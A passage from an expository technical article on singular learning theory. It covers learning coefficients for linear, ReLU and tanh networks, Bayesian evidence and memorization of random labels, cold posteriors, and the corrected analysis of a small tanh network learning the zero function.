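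With r = 1, one hidden unit is enough to represent the target, and the other is spare. The spare unit has no effect if either its outgoing weights or its incoming weights are all zero. Allowing for mixing between the units, each option gives a 12-dimensional surface. The loss rises in 28 directions away from either surface, so λ = 28/2 = 14. The two surfaces cross, so m = 2.

With r = 0, neither hidden unit is needed. Setting either A or B to zero leaves the 20 entries of the other free, which gives two families of solutions. In a third, slightly larger family, the two hidden units respond to the same pattern in the inputs and send the same pattern to the outputs, but in proportions that make their contributions cancel. Each pattern takes ten numbers to specify and the proportion takes one, so this family has 21 dimensions. That leaves 19 directions in which the loss rises, so λ = 19/2 =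 9.5.

In the smallest version of the model, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, the target affects only the multiplicity m and not the learning coefficient λ. With r = 0, the excess loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero on the cross described earlier, and λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With r = 1, the loss is zero on a hyperbola instead, λ is still 1/2, and m falls to 1.

The target has no effect on λ if the hidden layer has at least M + N units, because λ is then MN/2 for every rank. A network with ten inputs, 20 hidden units and ten outputs has 400 parameters and λ = 50, whether the target is pure noise or a matrix of full rank. A regular model with 400 parameters would have λ = 200, so the redundant parameters do reduce λ, but by the same amount for every target. A model can therefore be highly singular without being biased toward simple targets.

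### Adding layers

Aoyagi's 2025 paper also gives λ exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by any number of matrices in succession. The formula first picks out the narrowest layers, because these determine how cheaply the network can represent a low-rank map. If every layer has ten units, it gives the following values of λ:

| Matrices | Parameters | r = 0 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
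| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 | 46 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 50 |

With a single matrix, the model is regular and λ is the same for every target. Each further matrix adds 100 parameters but lowers λ for the low-rank targets. Aoyagi takes this fall as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. The explanation does not extend to full-rank targets, because depth does not lower λ for them (last column). Adding biases increases λ by half the number of outputs, whatever the target and the depth.

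### Nonlinear networks that imitate smaller ones

For a nonlinear network, the natural counterpart of a low-rank target is a target that a smaller network could have produced. Exact results are rarer in this case.

Aoyagi gives an exact formula for the learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each of several regions of the input space. The formula leaves out the hidden units that are never active, divides the rest into groups, and adds up the values that the formula for linear networks gives for each group.

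For deeper ReLU networks there is only an upper bound. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, suppose that a ReLU network with fewer or narrower layers generated the data. They prove that the average free energy of the larger network is then at most

nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the truth and C does not depend on n. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the smaller network. For other inputs, an extra term grows with the number of surplus units in the first hidden layer.

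The proof constructs a region of good settings and finds a lower bound on its volume. Surplus units have negative weights and biases, so they output zero. Surplus layers have positive weights, so they pass the signal on linearly, and the final layer reverses their effect. All these weights can vary over fixed ranges. Only the weights that copy the smaller network must be accurate to within about 1/√n. Each of those weights multiplies the volume by about 1/√n, which adds ½ log n to the free energy.

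Suppose the smaller network has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. It has 115 parameters, so λ_ReLU = 57.5. The same figure applies when the learner has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. That learner has about 1.02 million parameters, so d/2 is about 511,000. If its generalization error has an expansion of the usual form, the leading term is at most 57.5/n.

However, the constant C can be enormous. In this example, the construction requires about a million surplus weights to be negative. A prior that is symmetric about zero, with independent weights, gives that region a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), which adds roughly 690,000 to C. With a million examples, λ_ReLU log n is only about 800. Other regions of good settings may give a much smaller constant, but the theorem doesn't provide one. It guarantees good generalization with enough data, but doesn't show that a realistic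 dataset is large enough.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as tanh. If H* of the H hidden units are enough to represent the truth, the bound is (M + N)H*/2 plus a contribution from the spare units. The weights of the necessary units count in full, as in a regular model, while those of the spare units count for less. The spare units' combined output is a power series in the inputs, and every term of it has to vanish. When the incoming weights are small, the terms with high powers of those weights are already close to zero, so they barely restrict the weights.

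With one input, one output and 100 tanh units, the network has 200 parameters, so d/2 = 100. Kurumadani's bound on the learning coefficient is about 53.5 for a typical target that needs 50 units, and 5 for a target that needs none. For one-input networks like this one, the bound matches exact values that Aoyagi found earlier.

With more inputs, the bound can be too high. In the linear case, this can happen only when none of the three inequalities in the first table holds; otherwise the bound matches Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula. For the network with ten inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, the bound for the noise target is 10, but the exact value is 9.5. The derivation leaves out settings where a certain matrix loses rank, including those where hidden units cancel each other.

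### Checking the predictions and the estimates

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, tested the predicted error on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and 500 examples. The experiment varied the number of hidden units and kept the target fixed.

| Hidden units | Parameters | Regular prediction, d/2n | Singular prediction, λ/n | Measured average error |
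|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 |

The measured averages are 3% to 5% above λ/n. Doubling the number of parameters raised the measured error by only 23%, whereas the regular formula predicts a doubling. With one or two hidden units, the model could not represent the truth, and its errors of about 6.2 and 3.0, respectively, were almost entirely the fixed part that λ/n does not include.

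The exact values also provide a check on λ̂. In one small reduced-rank example with λ = 6, *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.329.

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) ran a much larger test. They generated deep linear networks with random numbers of layers and random widths, and gave about half the weight matrices a randomly chosen rank. They used each network to generate its own training data, started the sampler at the true weights, and compared λ̂ with Aoyagi's exact values. The estimates were close to the exact values for networks with up to 100 million parameters, and they remained accurate when the sampler started from a solution found by SGD instead.

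Another experiment tracked λ̂ during training. Deep linear networks that start from very small weights learn in stages, and the rank of the map they compute rises at each stage. λ̂ rose whenever the loss dropped, so the estimate responds to the complexity of what the network has learned so far.

Aoyagi's formula gives λ for the whole model, whereas λ̂ is a local estimate. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but had no proof. In the example with two hidden units and a noise target, typical solutions with A = 0 have a local coefficient of 10, close to the minimum of 9.5. Furman and Lau also tuned the sampler separately for each range of network sizes, and knowing the exact answers helped them learn how. Steps that are too small lead to underestimates, and steps that are too large can lead to overestimates or make the sampler break down.

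The same check is not yet possible for deep nonlinear networks. For a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau could only compare the fast sampler with a slower, more exact one, and the two agreed. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) point out in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* that the fast sampler has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. Their algorithm calculates local coefficients exactly, but only for models with two parameters.

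### Targets of almost low rank

The formula requires the true rank, which statisticians often use reduced-rank regression to find. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* points out that this is circular, because the measure of complexity depends on the rank being estimated.

Targets with exactly low rank are also exceptional. A matrix whose entries come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, has full rank with probability 1. In a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, almost every target therefore has λ = 50. The value falls to 42 for a target of rank 2 and to 37.5 for pure noise, but a tiny change to either target can bring it back to 50.

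With a finite sample, a nearly low-rank target can be as easy to learn as an exactly low-rank one. Suppose the target matrix combines two strong patterns with eight others that have a strength of only 0.001. Its rank is 10, so λ = 50. Yet with far fewer than a million examples, the learner can't detect the weak patterns, and its error should be close to the 42/n of a rank-2 target. Similarly, Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks still holds if the smaller network only approximates the truth, provided its divergence from the truth is much less than 1/n. These results can explain why networks generalize on photographs or text only if such data are at least this close to something a small network could produce.

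## A Bayesian learner given coin-flip labels

In reduced-rank regression, the pure-noise target had the smallest learning coefficient. Its counterpart in classification is fresh random labels. With K classes, the true distribution is then q(y|x) = 1/K at every input. A typical classifier represents this constant function exactly by giving all K classes the same score, even though a particular sample of labels looks irregular.

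Singular learning theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner generalizes well from random labels, in the sense that its Bayes generalization error Gₙ falls to zero as it learns to give each of the K classes probability 1/K. Every predictor has an accuracy of 1/K on new examples because the labels are random. With ten classes, the learner's log loss on new examples approaches log 10, or about 2.30 nats, the lowest possible. A network that gives 99% probability to an arbitrary class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine also has 10% accuracy, but its expected loss is about 6.12 nats.

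We can work out λ for a ReLU classifier with output biases. The inputs to the last hidden layer are pixel intensities or the outputs of earlier ReLU units, so they are never negative. If all the layer's weights and biases are negative, it outputs zero, and the predictions depend only on the K output biases. The excess loss is zero when these biases are equal, which imposes K − 1 conditions, and it rises quadratically as they differ. The other weights can vary over fixed ranges without changing the predictions, so λ is at most (K − 1)/2. It cannot be smaller, because for any values of the other weights, keeping the excess loss below ε requires the output biases to be right to within about √ε. With ten classes, λ = 4.5 at any width or depth, and λ/n is 0.00009 nats for 50,000 examples.

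The learning coefficient λ is small for coin-flip labels, at 4.5. Their free energy is high because of the fit term, which is about n log K, or 115,129 nats for 50,000 labels and ten classes. The complexity term λ log n adds only about 49 nats. However, the value 4.5 describes the limit of large n. At realistic sample sizes, the constant term in the free energy can be far larger than λ log n, because a typical prior gives very little probability to switching off a whole layer.

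### A limit on the evidence for random labels

A second argument needs no limit. It concerns the evidence, or marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the free energy:

p(y₁,…,yₙ) = ∫ φ(w) Π p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) dw

For fixed inputs, the evidence summed over all Kⁿ possible labelings is 1. This is because, for each w, the sum of the products equals the product of n sums, one per input, and each of those sums is 1 because the class probabilities add up to 1. The average evidence per labeling is therefore K^(−n).

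Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. For uniformly random labels, this gives

P(evidence ≥ K^(−n)/δ) ≤ δ,

or equivalently, the free energy is at most n log K − log(1/δ) with probability at most δ.

For CIFAR-10, n log K is 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,129 nats. The chance that the free energy is at least 4.6 nats below this is at most 1%, and the chance that it is at least 13.8 nats below is at most one in a million. Any architecture can therefore compress random labels by more than a few nats only by luck. The bound holds for every sample size and every prior, provided we choose the prior before seeing the labels. It also holds when the labels come from a fixed random table, if the training inputs are all different.

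A prior can raise the evidence for some labelings only by lowering it for others. With three binary labels, for example, there are eight possible labelings, so the average evidence is 1/8. A prior that favors constant functions might give 0.3 each to 000 and 111, which leaves an average of about 0.067 for the other six.

The same result is familiar from data compression. By Kraft's inequality, a sequence with probability Q gets a code of about −log₂ Q bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family of distributions doesn't determine a code until it is reduced to a single distribution. Averaging over a prior is one way to do this for a family of networks. Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, shows that a code fixed in advance compresses fair coin tosses by more than k bits with probability below 2^(−k), so the chance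 of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. He adds that a code designed after seeing the data can represent the observed sequence by the single digit 1. Training likewise chooses the weights after seeing the labels, so a memorizing network can assign its training labels a probability near 1 without violating the bound.

Weights that memorize the training labels exist, but the bound limits their prior probability. The weights that give each of the n training labels a probability of at least 99% contribute at least 0.99ⁿ times their prior probability to the evidence. With 50,000 random labels and ten classes, the bound then implies, with 99% confidence, that their prior probability is at most about e^(−114,622) in any architecture.

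### Memorizing samples with a uniform average

An upper limit on the evidence does not guarantee good predictions. For that we need the evidence to be close to the limit. The expected rise in free energy from one more random label is log K plus the current generalization error. Adding this up from the first label to the last gives

E[Fₙ] − n log K = E[G₀] + E[G₁] + … + E[Gₙ₋₁]

The shortfall in evidence is therefore the learner's total excess loss while learning. This is small if the prior gives reasonable weight to near-uniform predictions. Suppose parameter settings with total prior probability v assign at least e^(−a)/K to every class at every training input. Then the free energy exceeds n log K by at most na + log(1/v). With 50,000 examples, a = 0.01 and v = e^(−500), the excess is at most 1,000 nats, or 0.02 nats per example.

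The Bayesian average can predict 1/K even if no individual setting in the posterior does. For example, a model's parameter could be a complete table that gives one label to every possible image, with all tables equally probable under the prior. After 50,000 random labels, the posterior contains every table that agrees with them. Each of these tables has memorized the training set and predicts a new image's label with total confidence. But each possible label for the new image appears in an equal share of the tables, so their average is exactly 1/K and has a generalization error of zero. The evidence for any training set is exactly K^(−n).

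Trained networks show a similar pattern. In *Memorization in image classification*, networks that memorized the same random labels became more confident about unseen images as training continued, even as they disagreed more with each other. In further experiments, the predicted label for a test image, across different starting weights, was uniformly distributed. The average prediction of many such networks would therefore be close to uniform. But SGD produced these networks, so they are not samples from a posterior, and people normally use one network instead of the average.

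### Training as sampling at a low temperature

Whether posterior samples memorize depends on how heavily the likelihood counts against the prior. A tempered posterior weights each setting by

φ(w) exp(−βnLₙ(w)),

and its temperature is 1/β. The ordinary posterior has β = 1. A larger β, or lower temperature, has the effect of counting every label more than once.

Suppose one region of the parameter space predicts close to 1/K everywhere and has prior probability v, so its total weight is about v K^(−βn). Another region memorizes the labels and has prior probability s. Its loss is near zero, so its weight stays near s at any β. The evidence bound limits s to at most about K^(−n), so at β = 1 the memorizing region can outweigh the uniform one only if v is small. As β increases, the weight of the uniform region shrinks exponentially, and the bound does not prevent the memorizing region from outweighing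 it. If s is e^(−150,000) and n log K is 115,129, this happens at a β of about 1.3, ignoring the factor v.

Driving the training loss to zero resembles letting β grow without limit. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each SGD step to sample from a tempered posterior. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) describes plain SGD as the zero-temperature limit of SGLD. The training loss is near zero for memorized predictions and 2.30 nats for uniform ones, so minimizing it favors memorization.

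### Why λ/n does not describe a memorizing network

The formula λ/n comes from holding the network and the truth fixed while the number of examples n goes to infinity. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts singular learning theory's prediction in that limit. With random labels, however, the memorizing solution changes as n grows. The weights that reproduce the first 50,000 labels do no better than chance on the next 50,000, so a larger sample needs different weights that store more labels.

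*On information captured by neural networks* (2023) defines the amount of label memorization as the mutual information between the weights and the labels, given the inputs. The usual cross-entropy loss rewards high values of this quantity. For n perfectly memorized random labels from K classes, it is n log K. With 50,000 labels and ten classes, that is 115,129 nats, or about 21 kilobytes. This amount doubles when n doubles, but the complexity term λ log n grows only logarithmically, because λ is a constant.

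Choosing λ so that λ log n equals n log K does not make the formula describe memorization. At n = 50,000 this choice gives λ ≈ 10,641 and a predicted excess loss of λ/n ≈ 0.21 nats. At n = 100,000 it gives λ = 20,000 and λ/n = 0.20, so the predicted loss hardly falls. The prediction is also too low, since a network that gives 99% probability to arbitrary classes has an excess loss of about 3.8 nats.

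Capacity measurements also show that stored content grows with the number of examples. *Memorization in image classification* trained networks of different widths on subsets of CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth of the images to all of them. The width needed to fit random labels rose roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of examples, so doubling the dataset required networks about 1.3 times as wide. A network of fixed width eventually runs out of capacity as examples are added. The asymptotic formulas describe a learner with far more data than it can memorize, whereas the networks of Zhang and colleagues could still fit every label.

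### Measuring the evidence for true and random labels

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) reproduced the contrast between true and random labels with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their training set had 800 MNIST images, half of the digit 0 and half of the digit 1, and the model had 785 parameters, one for each pixel plus a bias. With weak regularization, the model memorized random labels perfectly, yet generalized well when trained on the true labels.

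They then compared its evidence with that of a null model, which has no parameters and gives both classes probability 1/2. The null model's free energy is 800 log 2, or about 555 nats. The regularization strength corresponds to the width of a Gaussian prior on the weights, so varying it meant comparing different priors.

With random labels, the evidence favored the null model at every regularization strength. The test loss was very high under weak regularization and settled at log 2 as regularization increased. With true labels, the evidence favored the null model under weak regularization but favored logistic regression at intermediate strengths. The evidence was highest at the strength that gave the lowest test loss. Smith and Le calculated the evidence from the training set alone, so in this case it predicted which prior would generalize best.

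The evidence bound makes the random-label result almost inevitable. Even the best of 20 priors would have only a 1% chance of beating the null model by 7.6 nats. The true-label result is more informative because no theorem guarantees that a given prior will do better than chance on real digits.

The experiment also shows that the evidence can differ greatly between true and random labels in a model whose learning coefficient λ does not depend on how complex the truth is. In logistic regression, λ is half the number of independent directions in the inputs for every truth that the model can represent with finite weights. The difference in evidence comes mainly from how well a model that has not memorized the labels can predict them.

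Models other than neural networks can also memorize random labels. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, repeated the comparison between random and true labels with Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions instead of on weights. They trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 using a common kernel that favors smooth functions. Each classifier separated one class from the rest with 15,000 images, and they combined the outputs. With random labels, the combined model reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy. With true labels, it reached 72.8% and 54.3%.

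To estimate the evidence, they trained a Gaussian process on two CIFAR-10 classes and a 20-layer residual network on all ten, varying the share of random labels. In both cases, the estimated evidence fell as that share rose. They conclude that these priors allow a very wide range of functions but give much more probability to the kind that fits real labels. A prior with no preference among labelings, like the one over complete tables, would give the same evidence at every level of corruption. The decline therefore supports their conclusion, if the estimates are accurate enough.

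It is less clear how far we can trust the estimates. For the Gaussian process, Wilson and Izmailov used a lower bound on the log evidence, which can fall faster than the evidence itself. For the network, they used a Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian around one trained solution, and they kept only the diagonal of the matrix that describes the Gaussian's shape. With random labels, that solution memorizes the training set, so the estimate leaves out the region of near-uniform predictions. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao finds another error: for the models studied there, the Laplace approximation and the related Bayesian information criterion misstate the log evidence by (d/2 − λ) log n to leading order. Smith and Le also used a Laplace approximation, though on a much simpler model, and they noted that the full calculation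 is impractical for deep networks.

Even exact evidence would not always rank trained networks by how well they generalize. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the evidence can be negatively correlated with generalization. One possible reason is that the evidence, as the sum of errors above shows, includes the learner's mistakes from the first example onward, while test accuracy depends only on its predictions at the end.

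### Approximate posteriors on random labels

Variational methods replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution and adjust it to maximize a lower bound on the log evidence. The bound has a term for fit and a penalty for moving away from the prior, so it directly tests whether memorizing random labels improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST and VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The networks memorized the labels when trained with ordinary dropout, but variational dropout removed every weight and left them giving the same prediction for every image, as a Bayesian learner should according to the theory.

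The variational method sometimes removes too many weights early in training even when the labels are real, so the collapse alone is weak evidence. A test that started from a network that had already memorized the random labels is more convincing. The method could keep the memorized solution, but the lower bound on the model evidence was worse than with no weights. The prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

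The starting point of the search can still decide the outcome. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks by SGD on a two-class version of MNIST, then spread each solution into a distribution over weights, chosen to minimize a bound on test error. With true labels, all their bounds were at most 0.23. With random labels, the average training error under the distribution rose above 10%. They remark that ideally the error would have risen to nearly 50% and the distribution would have been almost identical to the prior. The search seems to have stayed near the memorized solution even though a distribution with a lower bound existed.

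### Changing the temperature

Maurer and colleagues measured how training error depends on temperature. They start from an exact identity, which in the notation used here is

Fₙ = n ∫₀¹ E_β[Lₙ(w)] dβ,

where E_β is the average over the tempered posterior. The free energy is thus n times the area under the curve of training loss against β. Together with the evidence bound, this means that the training loss on random labels, averaged over β from 0 to 1, cannot be appreciably below log K. A prior full of confident but wrong functions has a loss well above log K at β = 0, which leaves room for a loss below log K at β = 1.

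Their experiments used SGLD to train the same fully connected networks on true and random labels. The training data were 8,000 images, either MNIST digits in two groups or CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles. The inverse temperature multiplies the average loss, so with the log loss, a value of 8,000 would give the ordinary posterior. They used a bounded version of the log loss, so this correspondence is approximate.

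On true MNIST labels, the training error fell from 50% to 17% at an inverse temperature of 500, and to 10% at 1,000. The networks fitted random labels only at low temperatures, reaching a training error of about 10% or less at an inverse temperature of 64,000, which is roughly eight times that of the ordinary posterior. The two kinds of label therefore give similar training errors at low temperatures but very different ones at high temperatures.

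Maurer and colleagues turned this difference into a bound on test error that uses only training data. At an inverse temperature of 64,000, the networks trained on true labels had the following errors:

| Data | SGLD test error | Bound | SGD test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.2% | 22.7% | 14.2% |

Unlike the classical bounds, this one distinguishes true labels from random ones, for which it stays above 50%. But it has to be calibrated because the sampler is not accurate enough for a rigorous bound. A guarantee would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷, while Maurer and colleagues used 0.01 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. They therefore rescale the measured area so that the bound for random labels reaches the known error of 50%, then apply the same factor to the true labels.

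On standard benchmarks, the temperature that gives the best predictions is often below 1, a finding known as the cold posterior effect. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) added varying amounts of label noise to CIFAR-10. With little noise, lower temperatures improved both accuracy and log loss on test images. As the noise increased, the benefit disappeared, and eventually lower temperatures made the predictions worse.

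Aitchison attributes the benefit on clean data to people building such datasets from images whose labels are almost certainly correct. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, likewise argue that common priors greatly overestimate the randomness in benchmark labels. If labeling the same image again would almost always give the same answer, a low-temperature posterior may describe our beliefs better than the ordinary one. When labels are random, labeling the image again gives an unrelated answer, so using a low temperature, which counts each label more than once, treats chance as information. The low temperatures that help with clean labels therefore also make a network most likely to memorize random ones.

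## A small network learning the zero function

A constant function is the truth behind fresh random labels, and the closest counterpart in regression is the zero function observed through noise. Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, uses this target to ask whether the theoretical λ describes learning from any realistic amount of data. The network has one input, 128 hidden tanh units and one output:

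f(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx)

The network has no biases, so its 256 parameters are the 128 input weights bᵢ and the 128 output weights aᵢ. Regularization keeps the output weights from growing to offset tiny input weights. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the excess loss is proportional to the average of f(x)². Vaintrob chose the example to favor singular learning theory, because the network can represent the target exactly and the model is singular there.

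### Why λ is 5.65 and not 64

If all the output weights are zero, the network outputs zero whatever its input weights are. The 128 input weights are then free, and the loss rises quadratically in the 128 output weights, so λ ≤ 64. The network also outputs zero if all the input weights are zero. Vaintrob argued that this second set of solutions does not add enough degeneracy to lower λ, and concluded that λ = 64.

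That conclusion was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, pointed out the error in a comment, Watanabe did so by email, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact formula for H tanh units with one input and one output:

λ = (H + t² + t)/(4t + 2), where t is √H rounded down

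With H = 128, t = 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. Watanabe assumes inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, but the exponent λ should be the same for Gaussian inputs because it comes from powers of small weights.

The coefficient is so low because the input weights can shrink. In the power series for f(x), the term in xᵏ is proportional to Σ aᵢbᵢᵏ for each odd k, and all these sums must be close to zero. Multiplying every input weight by a factor s < 1 multiplies the prior volume by s¹²⁸, but it also multiplies the kth sum by sᵏ, which allows a wider range of output weights. Shrinking therefore increases the volume of weights that keep f close to zero, as long as the orders k of the conditions that still constrain the output weights add up to more than 128. The odd numbers up to 23 add up to 144 and those up to 21 add up to 121, so this volume is largest when the input weights are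 just small enough that the condition on x²³ no longer constrains the output weights.

Kurumadani compares this kind of count to shopping on a budget. A shopper with a budget of 128 buys one item at each odd price from 1 to 21, then spends the remaining 7 on 7/23 of the item priced at 23. The total is about 11.3 items, and λ is half of that.

The local learning coefficient is still 64 at a typical solution whose output weights are zero and whose input weights are spread out. It is 5.65 at the point where all the weights are zero. A network whose input weights are fixed at random values, so that only the output weights are trained, also has a learning coefficient of 64. Training both layers thus lowers the predicted error from 64/n to 5.65/n, even though it doubles the number of trained weights. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe gives a predicted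 error of 500,000/n for training the output weights alone and at most about 13,737/n for training both layers.

### What n examples can detect

To find how much of the network's output a finite sample can detect, Vaintrob expands the output in Hermite polynomials. There is one for each degree k, starting with 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and they are uncorrelated when x is Gaussian. If we scale each polynomial to have an average square of 1 and give it the coefficient cₖ, the average of f(x)² is the sum of the cₖ². Each polynomial is a separate mode, or way the output can differ from zero. Only odd degrees appear because tanh is an odd function.

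For random networks with input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients cₖ² fall roughly as e^(−π√k). The rate depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh becomes infinite. That point is iπ/2, so the distance is π/2, and squaring the coefficients doubles the rate to π. By this rule, cₖ² is about 0.04 for the first mode and about 0.00000015 for the 25th.

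A mode of strength c² changes the expected log-likelihood of n examples by about nc²/2. If c² is far below 1/n, the change is a small fraction of a nat, so the data provide almost no evidence about that mode. Getting the mode wrong also adds far less than 1/n to the error on new examples. So only the modes with k below about (log n/π)² matter when learning from n examples. Since D adjustable quantities normally contribute at most D/2 to a learning coefficient, λ̂ is at most half the number of detectable modes.

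| Examples | Highest detectable order | Detectable modes | Ceiling on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 10 | 5 |

λ̂ would reach 64 only if 128 modes were detectable, which would take about 6 × 10²¹ examples. This estimate ignores constant factors, such as the size of the output weights, which could change it by a factor of a hundred or so.

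Vaintrob says a careful version of the ceiling is easy to prove, but only sketches the argument. The stronger claim that λ̂ grows in proportion to (log n)² is a conjecture, which would follow if the detectable modes could vary independently. The free energy would then grow as (log n)³, instead of as λ log n as in Watanabe's formula.

Vaintrob tested the conjecture with a sampling experiment, computing the expected loss almost exactly instead of drawing a dataset and varying the sampler's inverse temperature, which plays the role of n. The estimates followed the predicted quadratic curve. Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is notoriously hard to get right and that the measurement could be flawed.

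### How much the correction matters

Vaintrob extrapolated the quadratic curve to a plateau at 64 and concluded that λ becomes relevant only at astronomical data sizes. With the correct λ, the plateau is at 5.65 and involves modes only up to order 23. By the same rule, these modes become detectable at around 3.5 million examples, and many real datasets are larger than that. The theoretical λ can therefore be relevant to this network at realistic data sizes, although it overstates the network's effective complexity on smaller samples. With 10,000 examples, λ̂ is at most about 2, roughly a third of λ.

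The gap is much larger for wider networks. A network with 10,000 hidden units has λ = 50 and needs modes up to order 199, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples.

If the inputs are instead uniform between −1 and 1, as in Watanabe's version, and the input weights stay in the same range, the mode strengths fall by a factor of about 12 for each unit of k. Even the network with 128 units then needs about 4 × 10²⁴ examples before the mode of order 23 is detectable. Changing the input distribution leaves λ the same but can determine whether any real dataset is large enough for λ to apply.

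Vaintrob replied to the correction that the fundamental issue remains. Gerraty was inclined to agree for tanh networks, but objected that the argument depends on λ growing with the network's width. In a linear network, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, and Gerraty noted that ReLU networks can behave similarly. Vaintrob had already noted that ReLU modes decay less steeply because the ReLU function has a kink. The size of the finite-data gap in tanh networks therefore does not indicate its size in other networks.

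### Truths close to a singularity

So far the true function has been exactly zero. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the difficulty that a natural true function is unlikely to lie exactly at a singularity. Suppose the true function instead comes from a tanh network of the same size, with 128 different nonzero input weights and output weights so small that the output never exceeds a billionth. Representing this function exactly takes all 128 units, so the model is regular there and λ = 256/2 = 128. For the zero function λ is 5.65, although no realistic dataset could distinguish the two functions.

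In the earlier example of a nearly low-rank matrix, it was easy to tell which patterns could be ignored when the sample was small. Vaintrob considers a harder case, in which two matrices are trained so that their product reproduces a weight matrix from a neural network. The singular values of such matrices fall roughly as i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α = 0.4, the tenth singular value is 0.398 times the first and the eleventh is 0.383 times the first, so there is no natural cutoff between large and negligible values. Vaintrob omits much of the mathematics but reports that treating all values below a cutoff as zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate of growth.

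A simpler model allows exact results. In *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, Watanabe and Amari (2003) let the true distribution move toward the singularity as the number of examples, n, grows, so that its divergence from the singular model is proportional to 1/n. The difference between the two therefore stays at the edge of what the data can detect, however large n becomes.

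The conference version, by Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, works through a model with one output weight a and N input weights bⱼ:

y = Σ a bⱼeⱼ(x) + noise

The eⱼ are fixed, uncorrelated functions of the input. The singularity is at zero output, where either a or all the bⱼ vanish. Let τ be the size of the true function (the square root of its average square) and let s = τ√n, which measures how clearly n examples reveal it. The expected error is ν/(2n) to leading order, where ν acts as an effective number of parameters and depends on s. When the truth is zero, ν = 1. As s grows, ν approaches N, the value for a regular model that learns the products abⱼ directly. For large s,

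ν ≈ N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/s².

If N = 6 and τ = 0.05, then with 100 examples s is 0.5 and ν should still be close to 1. With 10,000 examples, s is 5 and ν is about 5.4. With a million, ν is just under 6. The effective complexity of the same truth rises because more of its structure can be detected with more data.

Near a singularity, the singular model can have a larger error than a regular model. This happens with N = 2 once s exceeds about 2.8, and with N = 3 when s is between about 3.8 and 6.8. The product structure gives extra prior weight to functions near zero, which probably pulls the predictions too far toward zero in these cases. With N of 4 or more, the singular model always has the smaller error.

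Watanabe and Amari also find that near a singularity, the model with the lowest free energy may not have the lowest prediction error. If the true function's divergence from the zero function is c/n, comparing free energies selects the model y = 0 with probability approaching 1, however large c is. But when c is large, that model's error of c/n is far greater than the error of roughly N/(2n) from learning the true function.

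### Local complexity without a Bayesian learner

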